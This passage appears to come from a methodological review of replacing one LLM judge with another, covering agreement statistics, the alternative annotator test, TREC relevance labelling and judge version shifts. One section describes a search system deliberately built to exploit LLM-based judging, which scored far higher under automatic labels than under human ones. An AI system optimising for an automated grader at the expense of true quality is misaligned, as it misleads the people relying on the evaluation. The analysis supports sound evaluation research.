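On average, GPT-4o agreed with human raters about as well as Llama 3.1 70B on categories, and slightly better than both open models on graded scores. Bavaresco and colleagues see this small gap as promising for reproducibility. The differences between tasks are far larger, though, and the averages hide cases where the choice of model matters a lot. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama on translation would have lowered agreement by 0.26, while replacing it with Mixtral on news summaries would have raised it by 0.19.

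The negative kappas on safety mean that the models agreed with people less often than expected by chance. Some models refused to answer or gave an explanation instead of a verdict, and the researchers replaced these replies with random verdicts. Random verdicts push kappa towards zero, so they cannot explain the negative values.

GPT-4o did best overall here but failed the second step of *Judge's Verdict*, so a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another. The models also agreed with people more closely on human-written text than on machine-generated text, which is a problem for benchmarks because their judges mostly grade machine-generated text. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend validating a judge against human ratings from the task it will be used for. The models they tested date from 2024, but the newer results below also vary widely by task.

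### When correlations do not carry over

Showing that a substitute judge agrees with the original judge, and that the original agrees with people, is weaker evidence that the substitute agrees with people than it seems, and the difference is large. Many researchers rely on this inference because they have no human ratings for their substitute.

To see why, rescale the scores of the substitute (S), the original judge (O) and the human raters (H) so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let a be the correlation between the substitute and the original, and b the correlation between the original and the humans. The substitute's and the humans' scores can then each be split into a part that the original's score predicts and a remainder:

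S = a·O + e_S
H = b·O + e_H

The remainders e_S and e_H are uncorrelated with O and have variances of 1 − a² and 1 − b². Multiplying S by H and averaging over all outputs gives the third correlation:

r_SH = ab + cov(e_S, e_H)

The covariance of two quantities cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations in either direction, so

ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)] ≤ r_SH ≤ ab + √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

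The first two correlations don't show whether the substitute's differences from the original bring it closer to human raters or take it further from them.

| Substitute and original | Original and humans | Lowest possible r_SH | r_SH if the remainders are unrelated | Highest possible r_SH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
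| 0.998 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The 0.88 in the second row is the average correlation between Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o in ExpertLongBench. If GPT-4o correlated at 0.70 with experts on the same outputs, Qwen's correlation with them could be anywhere from 0.28, making it a poor judge, to 0.96, making it far better than GPT-4o. The extremes are unlikely in practice, but the middle column is not a safe estimate either, because it assumes that the parts of Qwen's and the experts' scores that GPT-4o's scores don't predict are uncorrelated.

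As the substitute's correlation with the original judge rises, the range of its possible correlations with human raters narrows only slowly. If the original's correlation with humans is 0.70, the substitute's correlation with the original has to be about 0.998 to guarantee a correlation with humans of at least 0.65, and the noise ceiling is usually lower than 0.998.

The same problem affects yes-or-no verdicts. If the substitute matches the original on 90% of items and the original matches people on 80%, the substitute matches people on 70% to 90%. It reaches 90% if every disagreement with the original corrects an error and 70% if every disagreement adds one.

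These limits hold only if all three comparisons use the same outputs. Often b comes from the paper that introduced the benchmark, while a comes from a later test on newer systems. In that case, the two figures put no limit on the correlation between the substitute and human raters for the new outputs.

Researchers need to compare the substitute judge's ratings directly with human ratings. The human ratings used to validate the original judge often still exist, as they do for MT-Bench, so researchers can keep the cost down by running the substitute on the same outputs. They then need new human ratings only to check that the result holds for newer systems.

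### The alternative annotator test

Even a direct comparison leaves researchers to decide whether a correlation of, say, 0.70 is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace that decision with a more concrete one: whether the judge represents a group of raters at least as well as one of its members does. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The test, or alt-test for short, has six steps:

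1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, score how well the judge's rating matches those of the remaining raters, and do the same for the rater who was left out. For categories, the score is the share of remaining raters who chose the same label. For numerical ratings, it measures how far the rating is from theirs.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge scores at least as well as the omitted rater (ρ_f), and the share on which the rater scores at least as well as the judge (ρ_h). Ties count towards both.
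4. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the judge is than a person. If it is, the judge "wins" against this rater. With fewer than 30 items, a test that does not assume a bell curve is safer.
5. Repeat this for every rater, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

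Suppose raters A and B choose "pass" on a single item, rater C chooses "fail", and the judge chooses "pass". If C is left out, the judge matches both remaining raters and C matches neither, so the judge does better. If A is left out, the judge and A each match one of the two remaining raters, so they tie.

The choice of allowance, ε, can decide whether the judge wins. Suppose that over 100 items, A does better than the judge on 15, the judge does better on 5, and they tie on 80. Then ρ_f is 0.85 and ρ_h is 0.95. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. With an ε of 0.2, the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.01 before correction, so the judge can win even though A did better on more items. With an ε of 0.1, the p-value is 0.5 and the judge does not win.

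The larger allowance (ε) for experts makes economic sense because experts cost more, but it also makes the test more lenient where mistakes may matter most. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, almost every judge passed the test on every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost none did when it was below 0.05. As with an equivalence margin, researchers should choose ε before they see the results.

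Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. GPT-4o passed on six of the eight text-only datasets, Llama 3.1 on three and Mistral 7B on one. With the basic prompt, no model passed on human comparisons of MT-Bench conversations, where GPT-4o agreed with the majority vote 68% of the time. Both open models were small, and the researchers warn against generalizing from them to open models as a whole.

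The alt-test does not completely replace the older coefficients. On ratings of news summaries, Mistral 7B had the highest average ρ_f of the six models but a Pearson's r of only 0.12. Human raters had given a 5 for consistency 89% of the time, and Mistral also gave mostly 5s, so it often matched them but was little help in finding the bad summaries. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare ratings more weight in such cases. The test also still favors the majority to some extent. They prove that, for categories, a judge that always gave the majority label would get a perfect ρ_f, so representing minority opinions does not improve a judge's score, even though those opinions enter the calculation.

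The alt-test also requires the same people to rate all the items, which crowd workers seldom do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's rating and measures how much agreement within the group changes. It repeats this on many resampled sets of items. By default, a judge passes if the test can rule out that the judge increases disagreement by more than 10%. About 100 items are often enough.

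Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, though not every model on every dataset. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, the judges passed in 71 of 201 cases. This rose to 95 when each judge used whichever prompt worked best, but that gave judges up to five chances to pass on the same items. Counting only the best prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, and the closed GPT-5.6 Terra and the open Gemma 3 12B each passed on 8 of 17. The open models had at most about 14 billion parameters, so the study does not cover the larger open models that researchers would be more likely to choose as substitutes.

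Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every judge passed on a dataset of restaurant reviews, and none passed on one about persuasion. A dataset of images with known correct labels provided a check on the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

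One of the datasets also shows that pooling raters can hide a judge's failure within a demographic group. For ratings of chatbot safety, four judges passed when the test used all the raters. When Omar and colleagues repeated it within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two GPT-5.6 models failed among Latinx raters.

Both tests are easier to pass when the raters are weak. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random could pass if agreement between raters was below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Neither test can detect an error that the judge shares with the raters.

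### Unstable human ratings

All of this assumes that another group of people would give similar ratings, but sometimes they do not. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) examines three published human evaluations that other teams had repeated under closely matched conditions. Each evaluation had two reproductions, one that strongly agreed with the original study and one that did not. Huidrom and Belz then had groups of open-weight models do the same rating tasks. The table gives Pearson correlations between average scores for three to seven sources of text, and the last two columns show the range across the groups of models.

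| What people rated | Original study and reproduction 1 | Original study and reproduction 2 | Models and reproduction 1 | Models and reproduction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of fact-check explanations | 1.00 | −0.54 | 0.87 to 0.98 | −0.66 to 0.01 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.15 to 0.06 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Coherence of basketball reports | 0.93 | −0.57 | 0.98 to 0.99 | −0.63 to −0.55 |
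| Lack of repetition in basketball reports | 0.87 | −0.62 | 0.90 to 0.94 | −0.62 to −0.48 |
| Grammar of basketball reports | 0.91 | −0.42 | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.13 to 0.36 |

A researcher who validated these models as judges of coherence would have found near-perfect agreement with the first group of people and a clearly negative correlation with the second. The grammar ratings are also a real example of the chain problem, because the two groups of models correlated at 0.97 with each other but at 0.36 and 0.13 with the second reproduction.

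Huidrom and Belz argue that the models can settle conflicts between reproductions. They consider a reproduction more reliable when different groups of models agree with each other and with it. They suspect that some of the conflicting results came from data-processing errors, such as reversed signs, which is plausible given how negative some of the correlations are.

The strong correlations rest on very few data points, however. In the meeting study, much of the agreement comes from a single point, the human-written summaries, which scored far above those from the six systems. The correlations between the models and the original study range from 0.89 to 0.97 with the human-written summaries included, but the published averages give correlations of only 0.21 to 0.57 without them. The models clearly rated the human-written summaries as better, but they were much less reliable at ranking the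 systems. Using models to decide which human ratings to trust is also circular if researchers then use those ratings to validate a model.

People can also disagree because an item has more than one reasonable rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a comment whose toxicity depends on the cultural context. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", a rater who finds both defensible has to pick one. People and models may make that choice differently, and the usual coefficients count the difference as an error by the judge.

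Suppose that 60 of 100 comments have one right answer and the other 40 could go either way. Human raters label all 40 ambiguous comments "no". Judge A labels all 60 clear comments correctly but labels the ambiguous ones "yes". Judge B gets 10 of the clear comments wrong but labels the ambiguous ones "no". A agrees with the raters on 60% of comments and B on 90%, so a researcher would choose B, even though all of A's answers were defensible.

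The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected in the usual way performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by a method that accounts for multiple defensible ratings. Human validation can therefore favour the wrong substitute even when the raters are careful.

To handle ambiguous items, Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option to a yes-or-no question has the same effect. Neither change addresses ratings that fail to reproduce, for which researchers need a second group of people to rate at least part of the sample. Unstable human ratings also don't justify using the original judge as the standard, because most original judges were themselves validated against human ratings.

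## Rankings that match while individual verdicts differ

Many benchmarks publish one average score per system, and most readers look only at the order. A substitute judge can misjudge many individual answers and still produce the right leaderboard. Even surprisingly bad judges sometimes do this, but only under conditions that the rank correlation does not show.

### One prompt, five models

The clearest example comes from web search. Evaluating a search engine requires judging which passages are relevant to which queries. Microsoft's Bing team reported that a language model could do this about as accurately as people, but released no reusable software. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) therefore rebuilt the Bing assessor as an open-source tool that uses the closed model GPT-4o.

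The prompt contains a query and a passage for the model to score from 0 to 3. A passage scores 0 if it has nothing to do with the query, 1 if it is related but doesn't answer it, 2 if its answer is unclear or partly buried, and 3 if it is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer. The prompt also includes instructions to consider what the searcher probably wanted and how trustworthy the passage is.

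Upadhyay and colleagues tested the tool on data from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST organizes. Research groups run their search systems on the same queries, and NIST's assessors label the passages on the same scale from 0 to 3. A system's score on a measure called nDCG@10 is higher when it puts the most relevant passages near the top of its first ten results. The researchers calculated nDCG@10 once with the human labels and once with GPT-4o's, and compared the two rankings of systems.

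GPT-4o's labels agreed only modestly with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.31 to 0.37 over five years of data. GPT-4o matched about 75% of the human labels of 0, but only about 30% of the 2s and 45% of the 3s. Some of the disagreements were probably due to human error, as when an assessor gave the top score to a passage about the Thai flag for a query about the daily life of Thai people. Yet the system rankings based on the two sets of labels were very similar every year, with a Kendall's τ of 0.87 to 0.94.

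In *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) kept the prompt and replaced GPT-4o with four open models. They ran the two largest through a hosting service. The smallest, FLAN-T5-large, has 783 million parameters. The table compares each model's labels and rankings with the human ones.

| Model | Kappa, 2023 | Spearman's ρ, 2023 | Kendall's τ, 2023 | Kappa, 2020 | Kendall's τ, 2020 |
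|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.308 | 0.985 | 0.911 | 0.351 | 0.943 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.262 | 0.989 | 0.929 | 0.358 | 0.940 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.233 | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0.247 | 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.187 | 0.989 | 0.931 | 0.115 | 0.870 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.062 | 0.971 | 0.868 | 0.036 | 0.717 |

On the 2023 data, FLAN-T5's labels agreed with people barely more often than chance, but its ranking of the 35 systems was almost as good as GPT-4o's. Those systems form 595 pairs, and FLAN-T5's τ of 0.868 means it put about 39 of them in the wrong order, compared with about 26 for GPT-4o. Llama 3.3 70B got only about 16 wrong, despite a lower kappa than GPT-4o's. The four-level kappa slightly understates FLAN-T5's agreement with people. When Farzi and Dietz merged the labels into "relevant" and "not relevant", its kappa was 0.209.

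On the 2020 data, FLAN-T5's τ fell to 0.717, which means it put about 240 of 1,711 pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 50 for GPT-4o. FLAN-T5's kappa was close to zero in both years, so it was little help in predicting which year's ranking would be worse. The long prompt may be part of the reason for the drop, since FLAN-T5 had reached a τ of 0.81 to 0.88 with shorter ones.

In Farzi and Dietz's 2019 rankings, all five models had a τ between 0.862 and 0.898 with the UMBRELA prompt. Switching Llama 3 8B to a simpler prompt from the same toolkit lowered its τ from 0.894 to 0.786, a bigger change than any swap of models had caused. These results don't support Farzi and Dietz's conclusion that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt.

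The comparison with GPT-4o is also weaker than it looks in the table, because Farzi and Dietz copied GPT-4o's results from the earlier paper. For 2023, those results cover 82 queries, while the open models' results cover only 25. Llama's small lead could easily come from the difference in queries.

They also did not compare any open model's output with GPT-4o's, so the study provides evidence of validity but little direct evidence of fidelity. We can still infer something about how closely the rankings agree. If the correlations of 0.985 and 0.993 had come from the same queries, the limits described in the previous section would guarantee a correlation of at least about 0.96 between GPT-4o's ranking and Llama's. The low kappas provide no such guarantee for individual labels, so someone who used GPT-4o's labels to train a search engine could not assume that Llama would produce similar ones.

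### What averaging removes

A bad judge can produce a good ranking because random errors shrink when researchers average many items. Suppose that the true quality of the systems has a standard deviation of 0.10, and that the judge's score for a single item has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.50. If the judge scores one item from each system, the correlation between its scores and the systems' true quality is

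0.10 / √(0.10² + 0.50²) ≈ 0.20

Averaging over 400 items divides the error by √400, or 20, which leaves 0.025. The correlation rises to 0.10 / √(0.10² + 0.025²), or about 0.97, even though the judge is no better at scoring any single item.

Averaging does not remove a bias towards or against a particular system. If a judge scores one chatbot 0.05 too high on every answer, its average will also be 0.05 too high. With such biases included, the correlation is

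r = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_b² + σ_e² / n)

Here σ_q is the standard deviation of the systems' true quality, σ_b that of the judge's biases towards individual systems, σ_e that of its random errors, and n the number of items per system. Only the random-error term is divided by n.

| Items per system | No system-specific bias | Biases with a standard deviation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
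| 100 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The two judges look identical on single items, but averaging over 400 items makes the difference obvious. The biased judge's correlation never exceeds 0.89, however many items it scores. A low item-level correlation therefore doesn't show whether averaging will correct the ranking.

A bias that affects all systems equally does not change their ranking. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case, though with models that are now old. It compared 13 ways of marking nine language models' answers to 400 trivia questions. One was a program that used no language model and marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer word for word. Its agreement with people (Scott's π) was 0.64, far below the high 0.80s of the best judges. Yet its ranking of the nine models had a Spearman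 correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, about as good as GPT-4 Turbo's. Mistral 7B, used as a judge, reached 0.98 with a π of 0.66.

Thakur and colleagues attribute the matching rankings to consistent bias. The nine models also ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, so many of the differences between them were large. In search benchmarks like TREC, different systems often return the same passage, so if the judge mislabels it, the error affects all of their scores and partly cancels out in the comparison.

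In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) used ten language models, each with four prompt formats, and eight reward models (models trained to give a response a single quality score) to judge answers from 63 systems to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts. They compared the resulting system rankings with one based on human votes from Chatbot Arena. They argue that a judge's errors affect a ranking less if they fall evenly across systems. A judge that is accurate overall but favors one system will rank that system incorrectly. Consistent with this, the judges best at choosing between individual answers on another benchmark were not always the best at ranking systems.

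The open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B produced the best ranking, with a τ of 0.83. GPT-4o had 0.82, and even Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.78. These results are encouraging for anyone replacing GPT-4o, with two reservations. Gera and colleagues report each model's best combination of prompt format and averaging method, chosen by its agreement with the same human ranking, so the figures are somewhat inflated. Also, at a τ of 0.83, about 166 of the 1,953 pairs are still in the opposite order from the human ranking. Qwen and GPT-4o may get different pairs wrong, so switching judges could noticeably change a leaderboard even though both agree with people about equally well.

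A more recent test had much worse results. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five closed models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which a user had already voted. Before running the judges, they registered a prediction that agreement on individual verdicts would be low but the median τ for the ranking of the nine chatbots would be above 0.8. Agreement on individual verdicts was low, as predicted, but the median τ was only 0.67.

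| Judge | Kappa with human votes | τ with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 |

GPT-6 Luna's kappa is close to the 0.062 that FLAN-T5 got on the 2023 search data, but Luna's ranking was almost unrelated to the human one. The difference looks like system-specific bias. The voters ranked the three Anthropic chatbots last, and Luna favored them far more than the voters did. Collecting more verdicts didn't fix this. On 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the voters' favorite in 22 after only 25 verdicts per pair. Luna failed to do so in 16 of the 23, even with the largest available samples of up to 100 verdicts.

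Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have hurt its performance. A single user's vote is also a noisy standard, which lowers every judge's kappa. Han and Kim had planned to include an open-weight judge but dropped it for logistical reasons, so the study does not test an open substitute. It does show that researchers can't assume a judge's ranking will be good when its agreement on individual verdicts is low.

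### Close competitors and short leaderboards

As with individual responses, a high overall correlation is weak evidence that a judge can separate systems of similar quality. With 400 items per system and normally distributed errors, the biased judge from the calculation above puts two systems in the right order more than 99% of the time if their true quality differs by 0.20, but only about 60% of the time if it differs by 0.02. Unlimited items would raise the second figure only to 61%. The same judge's correlation with true quality falls from 0.87 across all systems to 0.34 within a leading group whose quality has a standard deviation of 0.02.

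*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) shows the same pattern in investment-banking tasks. Four systems did work such as extracting the terms of a bond or writing a company profile, and four closed judges scored the 104 outputs from 0 to 5 on seven criteria. All four judges ranked the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B last, with an average score of 3.15. The other three systems averaged within 0.22 points of one another, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 4.31, Claude Opus 4.7 at 4.30 and GPT-5.5 at 4.09.

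| Judge | System ranked first | System ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Llama 3.3 70B |

As judges, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 disagreed about more than first place. Opus came first or second with every judge, so these two ordered the three leaders in exactly opposite ways. They agreed on the three pairs that included Llama and disagreed on the other three, which gives a τ of 0. Yet their scores across the 20 combinations of system and task had a Spearman correlation of 0.66. A researcher who saw only that figure might expect the two judges to agree on the winner.

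GPT-5.5 and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.03 over the same 20 combinations. This is weak evidence that judges favor their own model families, although Ahuja calls it the study's strongest sign of that. With 20 points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.5, and because no human raters scored the outputs, we can't tell whether GPT-5.5, Gemini or neither was right. Ahuja more convincingly recommends treating the three leaders as tied and choosing among them on cost, speed and suitability for the task.

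Short leaderboards also make rank correlations crude. Four systems form only six pairs, and two judges ordering them at random would produce the same ranking one time in 24. Han and Kim's nine systems form 36 pairs, so a drop in τ from 0.889 to 0.667 means disagreement on four more pairs. They simulated judges that made as many errors as the real ones, but at random. Every real judge's τ, even Luna's, fell within the simulated range. The τ alone could not show that Luna was biased. The evidence for that came from comparing its preferences with the voters' for each company's chatbots.

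### Identical rankings in GENIUS

Researchers sometimes use matching rankings to support a much stronger claim. *GENIUS* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests image generation with 510 tasks that require following a newly invented rule, for example that a plain blue square means "remove this object". Gemini 3 Pro scores the images. To check the results, An and colleagues repeated the evaluation with the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They report that the rankings "remain identical" and conclude that the gaps between systems come from the systems themselves, not from the use of one particular judge.

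The rankings are not quite identical, and the appendix describes them more cautiously as "largely consistent". Out of 78 pairs, two change order:

| System | Overall score from Gemini 3 Pro | Overall score from Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues' own method | 32.92 | 23.91 |
| Qwen-Image | 30.58 | 25.67 |
| GLM-Image | 24.71 | 17.45 |
| SeeDream 4.0 | 21.26 | 17.74 |

That is a τ of about 0.95, which is excellent, and one of the two changes may not be real. The published Gemini results list the same three scores for Qwen-Image on two tasks, probably because of a copying error. But that change affects a claim that matters to An and colleagues, since their method beats Qwen-Image with one judge and loses to it with the other. Their main comparison is with Bagel, the existing system their method modifies, and it holds up better. The method improves Bagel's score by 6.2 points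 with Gemini as the judge and 4.9 with Qwen.

Matching rankings can hide very different gaps, which is a larger problem than the two swapped pairs. On tasks where a rule contradicts common knowledge, both judges ranked Nano Banana Pro first and GPT-Image second for following the rule. Nano Banana Pro had a clear lead of 9.5 points when Gemini was the judge, but a lead of only 0.5 points, practically a tie, when Qwen was.

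The overall scores Gemini gave also range from 10 to 57, so most of the pairs were easy to order. If both judges overrated the same systems, they would agree just as well. An and colleagues compared Gemini with five human experts on only 100 images from two systems and found correlations of about 0.96. This is good evidence that Gemini's scores for those images were sensible, but it does not establish the order of the other systems or validate Qwen.

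### Replacing human assessors in search

Information retrieval, the field that studies search, has debated most thoroughly how much a matching ranking proves. In 2024, TREC used UMBRELA alongside NIST's human assessors. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay et al., 2024) compared the two rankings of 75 entries and found a τ of 0.89. It concluded that UMBRELA's labels can replace fully manual ones for measuring how well whole systems perform. Having people help with the labeling did not appear to raise the correlation, so the extra expense seemed to bring no clear benefit.

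*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) rejects this conclusion. It points out that some of the 75 entries were so weak that almost any method would rank them low, which raises τ. Among the top 20 entries by human assessment, τ was only 0.51, so the two methods ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. UMBRELA's labels put the human assessors' fifth-ranked entry first and their top-ranked entry sixth. Researchers mostly use these test collections to show that a new system beats the best existing ones, so disagreement at the top is especially damaging.

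Random errors also lower the correlation among close competitors, so the drop to 0.51 does not by itself prove that UMBRELA is biased. The human ranking was noisy too, because assessors had judged only 27 queries, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge. A second group of assessors might have disagreed with the first about many of the top 20. Without comparing two such groups, we don't know how far 0.51 is below the noise ceiling.

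Clarke and Dietz's other evidence is harder to explain as noise. They had entered a system built to exploit automatic judging. It pooled results from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and ranked the passages by those grades and by further comparisons from a language model. The system ranked fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the human assessors' labels. It did not use UMBRELA's exact prompt, so keeping a judge's prompt secret would not prevent this kind of exploitation.

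They also simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA's labels to reorder its results before submitting them. The reordering improved the results according to the human assessors, but the correlation between the UMBRELA and human rankings of the top 60 systems fell from about 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, which means the two rankings disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels but 0.68 to 0.72 with the human ones.

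Dietz's blog post *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* uses BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method, to illustrate the problem. If researchers define the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, BM25 gets a perfect score without being a perfect search engine. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found a less contrived example, in which LLM judges favored LLM-based search systems strongly enough to reverse the human ranking. A correlation measured on older systems can therefore become outdated once developers build the judge, or something like it, into new ones, which is easier when the judge's weights are open.

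A judge that disagrees with people mostly on close pairs may still produce a sound overall ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that the usual tests of judges, such as agreement on individual pairs, can make a capable judge look bad because they are dominated by items of nearly equal quality, where errors are expected and do little harm to the overall ranking. In a simulation and on two sets of texts rated by people, results on these tests were only weakly related to how accurately a judge ranked all the items.

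This argument works well for someone who wants a rough ordering of a wide field, and it explains FLAN-T5's success on the 2023 data. It is much less useful to a team checking whether its new system beats the current leader, because that comparison is usually close. Brocai and Becker recommend evaluating judges separately on close and distant pairs, preferably against human rankings. In the TREC dispute, that would have meant publishing the 0.51 for the top 20 alongside the 0.89 for the whole field.

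## Changes in score level, order and resolution

A low correlation between an old judge and a new one shows that the scores have changed, but not how. The new judge might be harsher on everything, give the criteria different weights, or no longer tell good work from bad. The remedy depends on which of these has happened. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang distinguish them by writing a judge's score as a formula:

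s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of item x on each criterion, such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The judge totals these assessments using the weights w, which determine how much each criterion counts. It then adds a constant b, which makes it more generous or harsher overall, and uses the function g to convert the result to its score scale.

If only b changes, the level of the scores changes but the order of the items stays the same. The simplest case is the judge that scored every response one point lower. The remedy is calibration, which uses items that both judges have scored to work out a conversion from old scores to new ones.

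If the proportions of the weights change, some items swap places. Suppose the old judge weighs soundness and novelty equally, and the new one counts soundness three times as much:

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 5.25 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

B falls from first place to last under the new judge. The old judge gave both A and C a 6, but the new judge gives one a 7 and the other a 6, so no conversion of the old scores can reproduce the new ones. A researcher has to rescore every item with the new judge or keep using the old one.

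If g becomes nearly flat, items with very different totals get almost the same score, and the judge loses resolution. Calibration can't restore distinctions missing from the scores, so the researcher should not adopt the new judge.

### Three version changes on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang used this model to test the common belief that newer judges are stricter. They took 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers had scored soundness and identified flaws. Two successive versions of each of three open-weight models scored these proposals with the same prompt and decoding settings. The researchers preregistered their main analyses.

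Of the proposals, 48 were reserved for auditing judges. The table gives results for the rest. It reports changes in the average score in standard deviations (SD) and agreement on order as Kendall's τ.

| Version change | Average score | τ between versions | τ between two runs of the old version | τ between two runs of the new version | Change in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 37% |
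| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 59% |

The belief that newer judges are always stricter is therefore wrong. Yang and colleagues had already found that newer judges are not reliably better.

Qwen's scores changed mainly in level. The average rose by about 0.3 standard deviations on both the audit set and the other proposals, and Qwen became better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones.

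Gemma's average score changed little because larger changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals, but 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest. It also had the highest correlation with the human reviewers' soundness scores of all six judges (0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others). A researcher trying to reproduce the old Gemma's scores would reject the new version, even though it was the better judge.

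Mistral lost its resolution. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% changed. Picking a new top 30% at random would change about 70% of them.

The 59% calls for some caution, though, because rerunning the old Mistral already changed 38% of its selection. Figures in the study's appendix also imply a change of about 34% for Mistral and 52% for Gemma on a set of 220 proposals, and Zhang and Yang do not explain the difference. The 93% is more solid evidence of a collapse, because the selection depends heavily on how one breaks ties when most proposals have the same score.

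The new Mistral's written reasons were still specific to each proposal, and when the prompt asked only for a list of defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. It still seemed able to assess the proposals, and the problem lay in turning the assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt reduced the share of audit-set proposals with the most common score from about 90% to between 50% and 73%, depending on the temperature. The same model's scores did not collapse in this way on a set of code reviews, so a loss of resolution can be specific to a particular combination of model, prompt and task.

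Newer models may have more information about the research, which could explain all these changes. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same factual notes about each proposal. The gap between versions barely changed, and irrelevant notes had at least as much effect as relevant ones.

Nobody can observe the weights in the formula, and its assumption that both versions assess each criterion in the same way seems doubtful. Zhang and Yang had another language model compare the two versions' written reasons for proposals whose scores had moved by at least a point. It judged the reasons to be the same in substance in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. No human checked these labels, but they suggest that the newer versions often identified different flaws.

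### What recalibration recovers

The usual way to calibrate is to fit a straight line that predicts new scores from old ones:

new score ≈ γ · old score + δ

Here γ stretches or compresses the scale, and δ shifts it. Zhang and Yang fitted this line on 24 proposals from the audit set and applied it to other proposals. The correction failed for both Qwen and Gemma. Qwen's corrected scores were off by slightly more than the uncorrected ones, in the opposite direction. For Gemma, γ came out implausibly large, at 2.5, because the old version had scored all the audit proposals between 6 and 8, a range too narrow to estimate the slope reliably.

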